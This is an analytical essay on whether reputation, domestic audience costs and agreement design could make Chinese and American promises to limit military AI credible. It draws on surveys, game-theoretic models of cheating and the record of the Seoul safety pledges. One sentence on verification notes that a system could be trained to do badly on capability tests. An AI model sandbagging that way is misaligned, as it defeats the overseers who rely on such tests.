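Weeks reasoned that a public threat binds an autocrat if powerful people at home dislike empty threats and could punish him for making one, and if foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. The main obstacle to punishing him is coordination, because an official who plots alone will probably go to prison. If an official would gain 5 from a successful coup and lose 20 from a failed one, he should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 80%. When the leader controls the secret police, officials dare not sound each other out, so none of them can be that confident. Nikita Khrushchev lacked such control in 1964. His colleagues secured the KGB's cooperation before they ousted him, and nearly all of them kept their posts.

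Weeks tested the argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999 by looking at how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. She estimated the chance at about 27% when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, and 48% when it was a "personalist" regime, in which one man controls appointments and the security services. Many of the disputes in her data involved no threat, a flaw that Downes and Sechser later pointed out.

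China was a single-party state in this scheme, but it has moved towards the personalist type under Xi. The legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, and his allies filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The purge may mean Xi still had rivals to fear, but it must also have made the remaining officers more careful. Foreigners can no longer easily tell whether anyone could remove him.

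Senior officials would have one advantage over voters in policing an AI promise, because some of them would know about a secret breach even if the press never reported it. However, they would include the generals who had wanted the weapon. Senior officials might turn on Xi if the breach brought new American sanctions, but they would be punishing him for a failed policy rather than a broken promise, and they would not have even that reason if the breach stayed secret.

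### Protests that Beijing allows or stops

Beijing can also show that it is vulnerable at home by letting people protest. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that anti-foreign protests are informative because they are risky for an authoritarian government and politically damaging to repress. Protesters outside an embassy may turn on the party if it makes concessions. Allowing protests therefore makes compromise more dangerous for the government, while preventing them shows that it wants room to negotiate.

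Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Beijing let students besiege the American embassy for several days. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. The Chinese authorities prevented street protests and released the American crew after 11 days in return for a letter saying that Washington was "very sorry". Weiss found that Beijing's handling of protest affected how resolute American officials thought China was.

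Online anger may work in a similar way. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) argues that when China seized Scarborough Shoal in 2012, a wave of online nationalism helped it deter the Philippines from resisting. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts about a hypothetical crisis that began behind closed doors. At that stage, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. Once the scenario included Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those from six other countries in the region to raise their estimates of China's resolve.

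These signals make Chinese threats easier to believe, but they add little credibility to a promise of restraint. To commit itself to an AI limit in this way, Beijing would have to let people campaign publicly for the limit, so that dropping it would anger an existing movement, and the party has spent years preventing such movements.

### What the Chinese public punishes

Several researchers have used survey experiments to test whether Chinese citizens mind when their government fails to do what it said it would. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two on territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other reminding people of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, which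 suggests that many valued tough talk for its own sake.

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 experiment in which people in China were asked about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. It concludes that leaders could make concessions easier by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic costs of war. American military threats could make the public more hostile. A government that can persuade its citizens to accept concessions to Japan could probably also persuade many of them to excuse breaking an AI agreement with the United States.

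The most relevant figures come from *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen 2021). Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015, recruiting them from an online panel whose members were younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. According to a 2018 preprint of the study, 3,261 of the respondents read a translation of Tomz's story about a country that invades its neighbour. An empty threat raised disapproval of the Chinese government by 12 points, compared with 16 in the American original.

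As the crisis escalated, the penalty for backing down changed differently in the two countries. In Tomz's survey, disapproval rose by 32 points when the president backed down after American forces had fought and taken casualties. In China the increase at that stage was only 13 points. It was about 7 points when the government had displayed or used force without losing any soldiers, which is less than the penalty for backing down from a verbal threat alone. Li and Chen suggest that the public was rewarding the government for showing strength.

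In May 2015 they tested reactions to a broken promise among a further 2,114 people, who read that the United Nations was sending peacekeepers to a war zone. In one version China stayed out. In the others it promised to take part and then sent troops, sent none, or sent them and withdrew them halfway through. The mission failed in every version. Disapproval was 7 points higher when China promised troops and sent none than when it stayed out, and 10 points higher when it withdrew them. Disapproval was no different when China kept its promise than when it stayed out, so people were evidently not objecting to the promise itself.

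Among respondents who disapproved of a broken promise and gave a reason, 62% mentioned damage to China's international reputation and credibility. This is good evidence that many Chinese citizens care whether their government keeps its word. But the promise was to help the United Nations, and breaking it only saved China troops and money. An AI agreement would restrain China for the benefit of a rival, and breaking it could give China a better weapon.

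Nationalist opinion could even make it harder to keep such an agreement than to break it. If Chinese people read that American forces were using software that China's army had given up, some would blame Xi for weakness. The limit would be harder to defend than to criticize, because the press would not report any accidental war it prevented.

Xi has made one promise of restraint that resembles an AI limit. In September 2015, at the White House with President Barack Obama, he said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, where it was building artificial islands on disputed reefs. Within three years China had installed missiles there. In May 2018 the Pentagon cited the broken promise when it withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise. Beijing called the weapons defensive, and Xi did not visibly lose support at home. This is weak evidence about how the public would treat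 a clearer promise, because Xi had stated only an intention, which could change, and most Chinese people regard the islands as Chinese territory.

### What disapproval can do

Backing down from a threat raised disapproval by 6 points among party members in the survey and 11 points among everyone else. This fits poorly with Weeks's theory, which relies on people inside the regime. However, the party has about 100 million members, and very few of them have any say over who leads it.

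When Li and Chen asked what people would do if they were dissatisfied with foreign policy, 40% said they would do nothing, often because they thought ordinary people's opinions did not count. Another 17% said they would complain on social media, 11% would complain to the government and 2% would protest. Among party members with college degrees, whom Li and Chen treat as the closest match to the elite, half said they would do something.

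A small drop in approval may worry an autocrat more than it would worry an elected president, because an unpopular president can retire safely, while a party leader who falls in an uprising may lose his freedom or his life. Beijing therefore monitors online opinion closely, and a small protest about a broken promise could alarm it if people with other grievances were likely to join. This gives the leadership a reason to care about public opinion, but also a reason to hide the breach from the public.

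### Whether the public would hear of a breach

Every complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) is on record, so WTO disputes are a good place to study how Beijing handles accusations that it has broken an agreement. Chung (2025), in *Strategic Censorship?*, examined how 116 Chinese newspapers covered all the WTO disputes involving China. In disputes with parties other than the United States, the newspapers were far less likely to report cases against China than cases China had brought. They covered disputes with the United States fairly heavily, whichever side had brought the case.

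This difference was larger in party-controlled newspapers than in commercial ones, which suggests that the government was partly responsible for it. Chung argues that the government hides complaints made by neutral countries, which readers might believe, but allows some coverage of complaints made by hostile ones, which readers are likely to see as attacks.

A survey experiment on 1,656 Chinese adults supports this reasoning. People who read about an American case against China viewed international institutions and free trade more negatively than people who read about a Chinese case against the United States. The difference was smaller when the cases involved the European Union instead of the United States.

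If China broke an AI agreement and the United States complained, Beijing might let its citizens read about the complaint, expecting them to turn against the agreement. A finding by Swiss or Brazilian experts would be more dangerous to the leadership, so Beijing would be less likely to let the public see it. Military AI is also far more secret than tariffs.

The condition for domestic penalties to deter a breach gives a rough idea of how much censorship matters. In the American example, a president valued the military advantage of a breach at 3 points of approval. Suppose Chinese leaders value it equally, and that public discovery would lose them 9 points, about the average penalty in the peacekeeping experiment. If censors keep the chance of discovery to 10%, the expected loss is only 0.9 points, so the leaders gain more by cheating than they expect to lose. The chance of discovery would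 have to be at least one in three for the penalty to deter them, even if nobody welcomed the new weapon.

### Few people to press for limits

In Dai's account of compliance, groups that benefit from an agreement will defend it even if voters do not care about honesty. China has few groups that could do this. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how, since Xi took power in 2012, the government has crushed independent organisations and the rights lawyers and labour activists who might have taken up AI issues. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

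In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Wang warns against taking this result at face value, because censors have removed articles critical of AI policy. People in China can still complain about AI scams and lost jobs. Chinese courts have also protected some workers, and one recently ruled it unlawful for a company to dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his work. The party responds to such complaints when it thinks they threaten stability, but breaking a military promise would not put anyone out of work.

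Chinese experts can press for AI safety within limits that the party sets. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among specialists published after the May 2026 summit, describes a model law by legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The law would require systems that let AI workers report safety and legal concerns, and employers who retaliated would face a penalty of at least a year's wages. Even if the government adopted these rules, an engineer who reported a military breach of an AI agreement would be reporting it to officials of the state that had ordered it.

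### What Americans expect of a dictator

A Chinese promise could still reassure Americans if they believed that breaking it would hurt Xi at home. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether Americans expect a foreign leader to face audience costs. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 people to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American base next door to "Country A", which was randomly described as a democracy or a dictatorship. In some versions Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and in others he made no threat. The United States kept the base and Country A took no action.

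Participants then judged whether Country A's people would approve of how their leader had handled the dispute. The empty threat lowered the share who expected approval by 27.1 percentage points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before they knew how the story ended, participants also found the threat about equally believable from either government. It raised the share who thought an attack likely by 22 points for the democracy and 24 for the dictatorship.

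Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both bind themselves. This seems plausible for threats, but the participants only said whether people would disapprove, and a dictator may be able to ignore disapproval. The participants were also members of the public, and leaders may judge these things differently. Some historians doubt that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously during the Cuban missile crisis, even though he had strong reasons to.

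The experiment involved a leader's threat, not a promise. If Americans assume that a dictator's people would also punish him for breaking a promise, they may trust a Chinese commitment on AI too much and might accept weaker inspections than they need. People in Country A had presumably heard their leader's threat, but people in China may never hear of the promise or the breach.

### What Beijing could lose abroad

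Beijing has more to lose in the countries where it is trying to shape how governments regulate and buy AI. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan in 2024 to help other countries build AI capacity, and a global action plan in 2025. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that this diplomacy brings Beijing political and reputational gains in developing countries even when it is more performance than substance.

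Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. Wong and Fedasiuk expect some governments to adopt Chinese-style rules for convenience, because Chinese consultants advise their ministries and Huawei supplied the equipment in their data centres. That would make products that already meet those rules easier to sell.

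A proven breach might do less damage to this business than its size suggests. A government that has built its data centres around Chinese equipment would have to pay to replace it, and Chinese models are cheap. That government might also see little connection between a secret weapon aimed at the United States and a translation service for its hospitals. Downs and Jones would expect distrust to spread mainly to promises that Beijing values no more than the one it broke.

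Concealing an accident would probably hurt more. If a Chinese model had disabled hospitals in Indonesia and Beijing had known about the flaw for months, every country using the model would have reason to worry about its own systems. Who made the accusation would matter too. Many governments would discount a charge from Washington that rested on secret intelligence, but they would find it harder to dismiss the same finding from a laboratory in Singapore, which has good relations with both China and the United States.

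The South China Sea is a discouraging precedent. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled overwhelmingly for the Philippines in its maritime dispute with China, and found that China had violated the law of the sea convention. China rejected the ruling. Three months later the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, went to Beijing, announced his "separation from the United States" and sought closer economic ties. Even the injured country decided that it had more to gain from China than from holding the breach against it. The Philippines moved back towards the United States under Duterte's successor, but by then it had faced years of further pressure from Chinese ships.

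The content of an AI promise also affects how willing Beijing would be to keep it. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021) argues that Communist Party rule conflicts with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order based on state sovereignty. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons does not threaten the party, but foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres might, since they could learn how the state monitors its citizens. Beijing may therefore be least willing to accept promises that outsiders can check.

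### How Beijing sees promises, its own and America's

Chinese officials present their country as one that keeps its word. They often cite its 1964 pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China has kept the pledge for more than sixty years, but in that time it has not fought a war in which using nuclear weapons first would have been tempting.

Chinese officials are much more critical of the United States. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. It has continued to sell arms, and the Chinese foreign ministry regularly accuses it of violating the communiqué. American officials reply that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement. In a June 2019 white paper on the trade talks, the Chinese government accused Washington of repeatedly going back on what it had agreed. Officials have an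 interest in blaming the other side, so these complaints do not show how much they privately distrust it.

Yan Xuetong, a prominent international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, has argued that a great power's leadership depends on its strategic credibility, and that Donald Trump's first administration squandered America's. On this view, China should keep its promises because a reliable country can win partners from an unreliable one. One participant in Li and Chen's survey drew a more cynical lesson from American conduct, writing that promises mean nothing to powerful countries, because the United States breaks them and is still powerful. But only 5% of respondents put national interest above everything else, while 78% said that countries must keep their commitments.

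Distrust of the United States gives Chinese leaders less reason to comply, because an agreement that the next American president may abandon is worth less to them. In the earlier example, cheating gained a government 10 and put at risk cooperation worth 15. If Chinese leaders saw only an even chance that the United States would continue to cooperate, the expected value of that cooperation would fall to 7.5, and they would do better to cheat even if they were certain to be caught. This would be true even if they cared about their reputation as much as before.

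## Whether these costs can match what is at stake in AI

In the worked examples, a government that cheated gained 10 and risked losing cooperation worth 15. Advanced AI could make the gain much larger. Some analysts think the first country with AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work could win a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest worry that a rival that did not believe an American promise of restraint might start a war to stop the United States from gaining this advantage.

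### A promise made before the advantage arrives

In the model, State A is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and State B is its rival. An aggressive A would gain V_D by using the advantage to dominate B, while a restrained A would gain nothing. A knows which type it is, but B knows only the probability of each.

A moves first. It promises not to exploit its future advantage and chooses m, the amount it would lose by breaking that promise. B then decides whether to attack immediately. Each side loses c in a war. If B holds back, A obtains the advantage and either exploits it or leaves B alone. If A exploits it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c, so B would rather fight than submit. If A leaves B alone, both sides receive a payoff of zero.

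The model is easiest to solve from the last decision backwards. An aggressive A gets V_D − m if it breaks its promise and 0 if it keeps it. It therefore keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V_D

A must lose at least as much by breaking the promise as dominance is worth to it. B can work this out too, so if the condition holds, B knows it is safe with either kind of A and has no reason to attack. Both kinds of A also have good reason to make the promise, since B would otherwise attack and A would lose c. But if dominance is worth 100 and A loses 15 by breaking the promise, an aggressive A gains 85 overall by breaking it, and B knows this in advance.

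B cannot tell from the promise whether A is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive A would make it as readily as a restrained one, because the promise averts a war now and A can decide later whether to keep it. B can therefore rely only on the size of the penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest find one exception, an aggressive state that fears leaving its advantage unused even more than it fears war, perhaps because its rival might then build its own. Such a state might refuse to promise and so reveal that it is aggressive, but only if the penalty exceeded the value of dominance by at least the losses from a war.

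Sunk costs work even less well here. An aggressive A has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding war until it has its advantage, so it would match any sacrifice a restrained A was willing to make.

### When intentions can change

A president who means every word of a promise may hand the advantage to a successor who does not, or may change his own mind once dominance is within reach. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today, but sees a chance p that A will turn aggressive before the advantage arrives. If B waits, its expected loss is p × V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. B therefore holds back only if

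p ≤ c / V_B

If B would lose 20 from war and 100 from exploitation, the limit is 20/100, or 0.2. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will turn aggressive, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it waits. At 30%, the expected loss is 30, so B attacks even though it trusts A's present leaders completely.

This result assumes, though Patell and Guest do not say so, that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its rival. By their earlier result, it will do so only if dominance is worth more to it than m. If the penalty for breaking the promise were 100, a new president would keep the promise if they valued dominance at 80 but break it if they valued dominance at 150. The relevant chance is therefore the chance of getting a leader for whom the penalty is too small. Nobody has ever held this kind of power, so rivals have no record to judge by, and Patell and Guest think those rivals may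 assume the worst.

### From preventive war to a limit on AI

In this model, A breaks its promise openly, after it has already won. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would break its promise much earlier, to help it win. To apply the model to an AI limit, one therefore has to multiply the penalty by the chance of exposure, as in the condition taken from Keohane. One also has to change the rival's response, because a government that discovered a breach would probably stop observing the limit before it considered a war. Finally, the model has to allow both sides to cheat.

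Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have a simple model with these features. Their report is about fitting AI chips with devices that could prove how the owners had used them. In the model, two powers that both keep an AI limit get 1 each. If one cheats in secret, the other eventually finds out and an unrestricted race begins. The race may end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise one side wins and the loser gets nothing. Cheating does not pay as long as

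value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/1.35, or 74%. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, and a modest head start might provide that. A higher chance of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable. If it were one in three, a government that valued winning at 2 would need a 75% chance of winning before cheating was worthwhile.

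Reputation is not part of this condition. The agreement survives because the two governments fear a catastrophe and expect to catch each other's cheating quickly. This is encouraging, because a limit on AI might then hold even between governments that do not care about their reputations. It also means that reputation matters most when a government thinks the race would be safe or expects to hide its cheating for a long time.

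### Why a dominant state might not care about its name

Finke assumes that governments will be unable to switch off each other's AI chips, and concludes that reputation would then be a great power's main reason to respect a cap on AI training. But Patell and Guest point out that a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need later dealings with other governments, because it could take what it wanted or make it at home. Sums of money that look enormous today might also seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

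Patell and Guest do not think the reputational cost would fall to zero, because a country that dominated the world by force would have to govern resentful people instead of trading with willing ones, which might have made it rich. Finke similarly expects reputation to keep more of its value if countries with advanced AI still gain from trade with countries that lack it, though nobody can yet know whether they will. Patell and Guest doubt that the remaining cost would be enough to make a promise believable.

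A president who won the AI race would still face voters, so audience costs do not disappear in the same way. But those voters might be less willing to punish a violation if they were benefiting from it.

A ruined reputation therefore hurts the cheater mainly if its bid for dominance fails. Suppose that everyone will find out about the breach, that dominance is worth 100, and that a ruined reputation is a loss of 15 but matters only if the bid fails. A government with a 10% chance of success expects to gain 10 and lose 13.5, so it keeps its promise. With a 20% chance, it expects to gain 20 and lose 12, so it cheats. Cheating becomes worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about 13%.

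### Three reasons for less pessimism

Dominance may be impossible, because a country with far better AI would still have to prevent its rivals from retaliating, and a nuclear power needs only a few surviving missiles to do terrible damage. Patell and Guest stress that a rival is unlikely to be certain that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would want to use it to destroy other countries. If Beijing put the chance of an American advantage at 40% and the chance that Washington would then exploit it at 30%, the combined chance would be 12%, below the 20% limit in the earlier example. Beijing would wait, and even a weak promise that slightly lowered the 30% estimate would help.

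This reply works better for preventive war than for an AI limit. A government is tempted to break a limit when its own estimate of success is high enough, which in the example above means anything over 13%. An official who has spent years asking for money to win the AI race may well be that optimistic.

An advantage could also be brief. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Beijing expected to catch up after a few years of American dominance, it might put its loss at 40 instead of 100, and would then tolerate a 50% chance of a turn to aggression before going to war. The United States would also have reason to protect its reputation, because it would soon need partners again. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a lead in AI could keep growing, since better AI helps researchers build the next generation faster.

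Finally, a government can combine several costs. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules that AI systems should follow, and requiring a public process to change those rules. They accept that each measure is weak alone. Their combined cost still has to reach V_D, and a determined president could replace the officials and rewrite the rules before breaking the promise. But doing so would take time and warn Beijing, and that warning may be worth more than the penalties.

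### Which AI promises these costs could support

The promises that governments have made or might make about AI differ greatly in the gain from a breach and the chance of exposure. The table compares three of these promises using invented figures, with the cooperation at risk again set at 15.

| Commitment | Gain from breach | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
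| Notifying the other side of AI incidents | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | No |
| Keeping humans involved in military decisions | 6 | 0.2 | 3 | Yes |
| Capping AI capabilities | 30 | 0.7 | 10.5 | Yes |

Reputation can most easily support incident notification. A government that hides an accident avoids embarrassment and perhaps protects a company's sales, but it gains no weapon. It also has a reason to report its accidents, because it wants warnings from other governments in return. Accidents that cross borders tend to come to light, although a government could keep an accident secret for years if it stayed inside a laboratory.

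The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is more tempting to break, because software can act faster than an officer can read a screen. Compliance with it is also the hardest of the three to observe. According to Aarne and Petrie, even a monitoring device built into a chip would have difficulty detecting whether the chip was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. They add that some military uses of AI might not need a distinctive building that a satellite could spot. With the figures in the table, a state would do better to comply if the chance of exposure rose from 20% to just over 40%. Better evidence could therefore make this promise worth keeping, if there is a way to collect it.

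Better evidence would not make the cap hold, because the gain of 30 from cheating is twice the value of the cooperation at risk. A government would cheat even if it were certain to get caught. A cap would hold more easily if neither side believed a decisive advantage was possible. The gain might then be only 8, and an expected loss of 10.5 would be enough to deter cheating.

How visible a breach would be depends on what the agreement limits. Aarne and Petrie think it fairly feasible to verify limits on what goes into an AI system, such as the computing power used to train it. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Verifying a limit on what the finished system can do would require tests that no developer could fool, for example by training the system to do badly on them, and such tests are very hard to build. Limits on computing power are easier to verify, but a government could obey one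 and still pull ahead of its rivals, because better algorithms can produce a more capable system with the same computing power.

### What the design of an agreement can add

Negotiators can raise the cost of a breach or make one easier to prove, but every way of doing so makes some government less willing to sign.

Precise terms would help investigators. If the leaders in Shenzhen had agreed that a named officer must approve each target, an investigator would know what to look for. But a precise rule takes longer to negotiate, shows a government exactly what it may still do, and can go out of date as the technology changes. It can also discourage parties from signing. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers of a 2024 summit in Seoul asked Chinese AI companies to join a set of safety pledges built around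 red lines, meaning levels of risk that no company should exceed. Only one signed at the summit. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of pledges with similar wording but much less emphasis on red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

Voters and third countries can notice a breach only if the commitment is public. But publication also gives the deal's opponents in both countries something to attack, which may be one reason neither government has published the Shenzhen promise on military AI. A public accusation can also make a leader refuse to back down, as the Soviet government did for years over its radar.

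An independent body's finding of a breach would be more persuasive than an accusation from Washington or Beijing, but governments dislike handing over such decisions. Finke considers a milder version, a council of experts whose approval governments would need before they could relax a cap on AI. He expects some governments to see even this as a loss of sovereignty, because they might weigh unemployment against the danger of rogue AI differently from the council. A body that could declare a great power in breach would meet more resistance.

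The 2015 Iran deal had a way around this problem. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of serious non-compliance, and the old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto would only block the resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic penalties, but warn that a penalty nobody can stop is dangerous if the accusation is false. The snapback also still depends heavily on other governments' opinion of the accuser. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, most Council members rejected its right to do so. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China rejected the result.

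A withdrawal clause gives a government that wants to leave an alternative to cheating. Finke recommends four months' notice for a cap on AI training, which is shorter than the notice period in nearly three quarters of the 86 agreements he compares it with. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the outsider started building would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. But the clause also helps a member that simply wants to win. A country with a seven-month lead could give notice, wait out the four months and still be ahead, and it could argue that it had broken no promise.

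If reputation is too weak, governments could also put valuable assets at risk. Patell and Guest suggest an *escrow*, in which a third party holds the assets and keeps or destroys them if the owner breaks its promise. This penalty works even if voters do not care and foreign governments have no influence left. In the table, breaking the cap brought a gain of 30 with a 70% chance of exposure, so the total penalty would have to be about 43 to deter it. Reputation supplied 15, so the escrow would have to supply the remaining 28.

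Patell and Guest prefer AI chips to money as a deposit, because a government that got its money back after ten years could break its promise the next day. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it complied, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A country with a decisive advantage might try to take its chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and its rival at once. It is also hard to know how many chips would be enough, since AI might make them cheap. In a footnote, Patell and Guest raise the possibility of depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful.

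They think Washington is very unlikely to agree to any of this today, and that seems right. A host country could also threaten to seize the chips during an unrelated dispute.

The leading country has the most reason to refuse such terms. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a country with an 80% chance of winning the race would value racing at 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. Its rival would have to offer a concession worth at least 0.08, perhaps on trade. If intrusive inspections or an escrow lowered the value of the agreement to 0.9, the concession would have to rise to 0.18. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a weak agreement that the leader will sign and a strong one that requires a larger concession from the rival.

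### What companies paid for falling short of the Seoul pledges

Nobody has yet publicly caught a government breaking an AI agreement, so the closest test involves companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made safety pledges to the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their further promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

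When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies had not done everything they had promised, though several were only late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, includes frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. IBM and Samsung published something narrower, and the other six, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so the deadline and the publicity around it may well have prompted some of them.

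Publishing a document is the easy part of the promise, though, and the documents commit the companies to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%, three times the median. They found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

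The most prominent dispute was over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had promised in Seoul to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a longer report in June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

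Much of the argument was about definitions. Google had described the first release as a preview, and the lawmakers asked it to agree that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it. OpenAI, another signatory, published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, saying the model was "not a frontier model". No one had the authority to settle either question. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum and can revise their commitments on their own.

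Google received some bad publicity, which may have had a small effect. The company had refused to tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, but its reply to the letter said that the institute had. Neither of the governments that had received the pledges visibly penalised anyone. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft framework by the summit deadline, then missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Google and xAI. The Pentagon was not a party to the Seoul pledges, but a customer buying AI for national security might have been expected to care whether its suppliers kept their safety promises.

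The weak reaction to the companies is better evidence about bystanders, such as voters and third countries, than about the government on the other side of an agreement. It looks bad for reputation because companies should be easier to punish than states, since a disappointed customer can switch to another chatbot in minutes. But most customers lost nothing when a safety report came out late, and many probably never heard about it. A government that had given up a weapon in return for a rival's promise would pay much closer attention.

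In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, rather than leaving compliance to reputation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the law's text with the companies' voluntary commitments, and much of the text overlaps with them.
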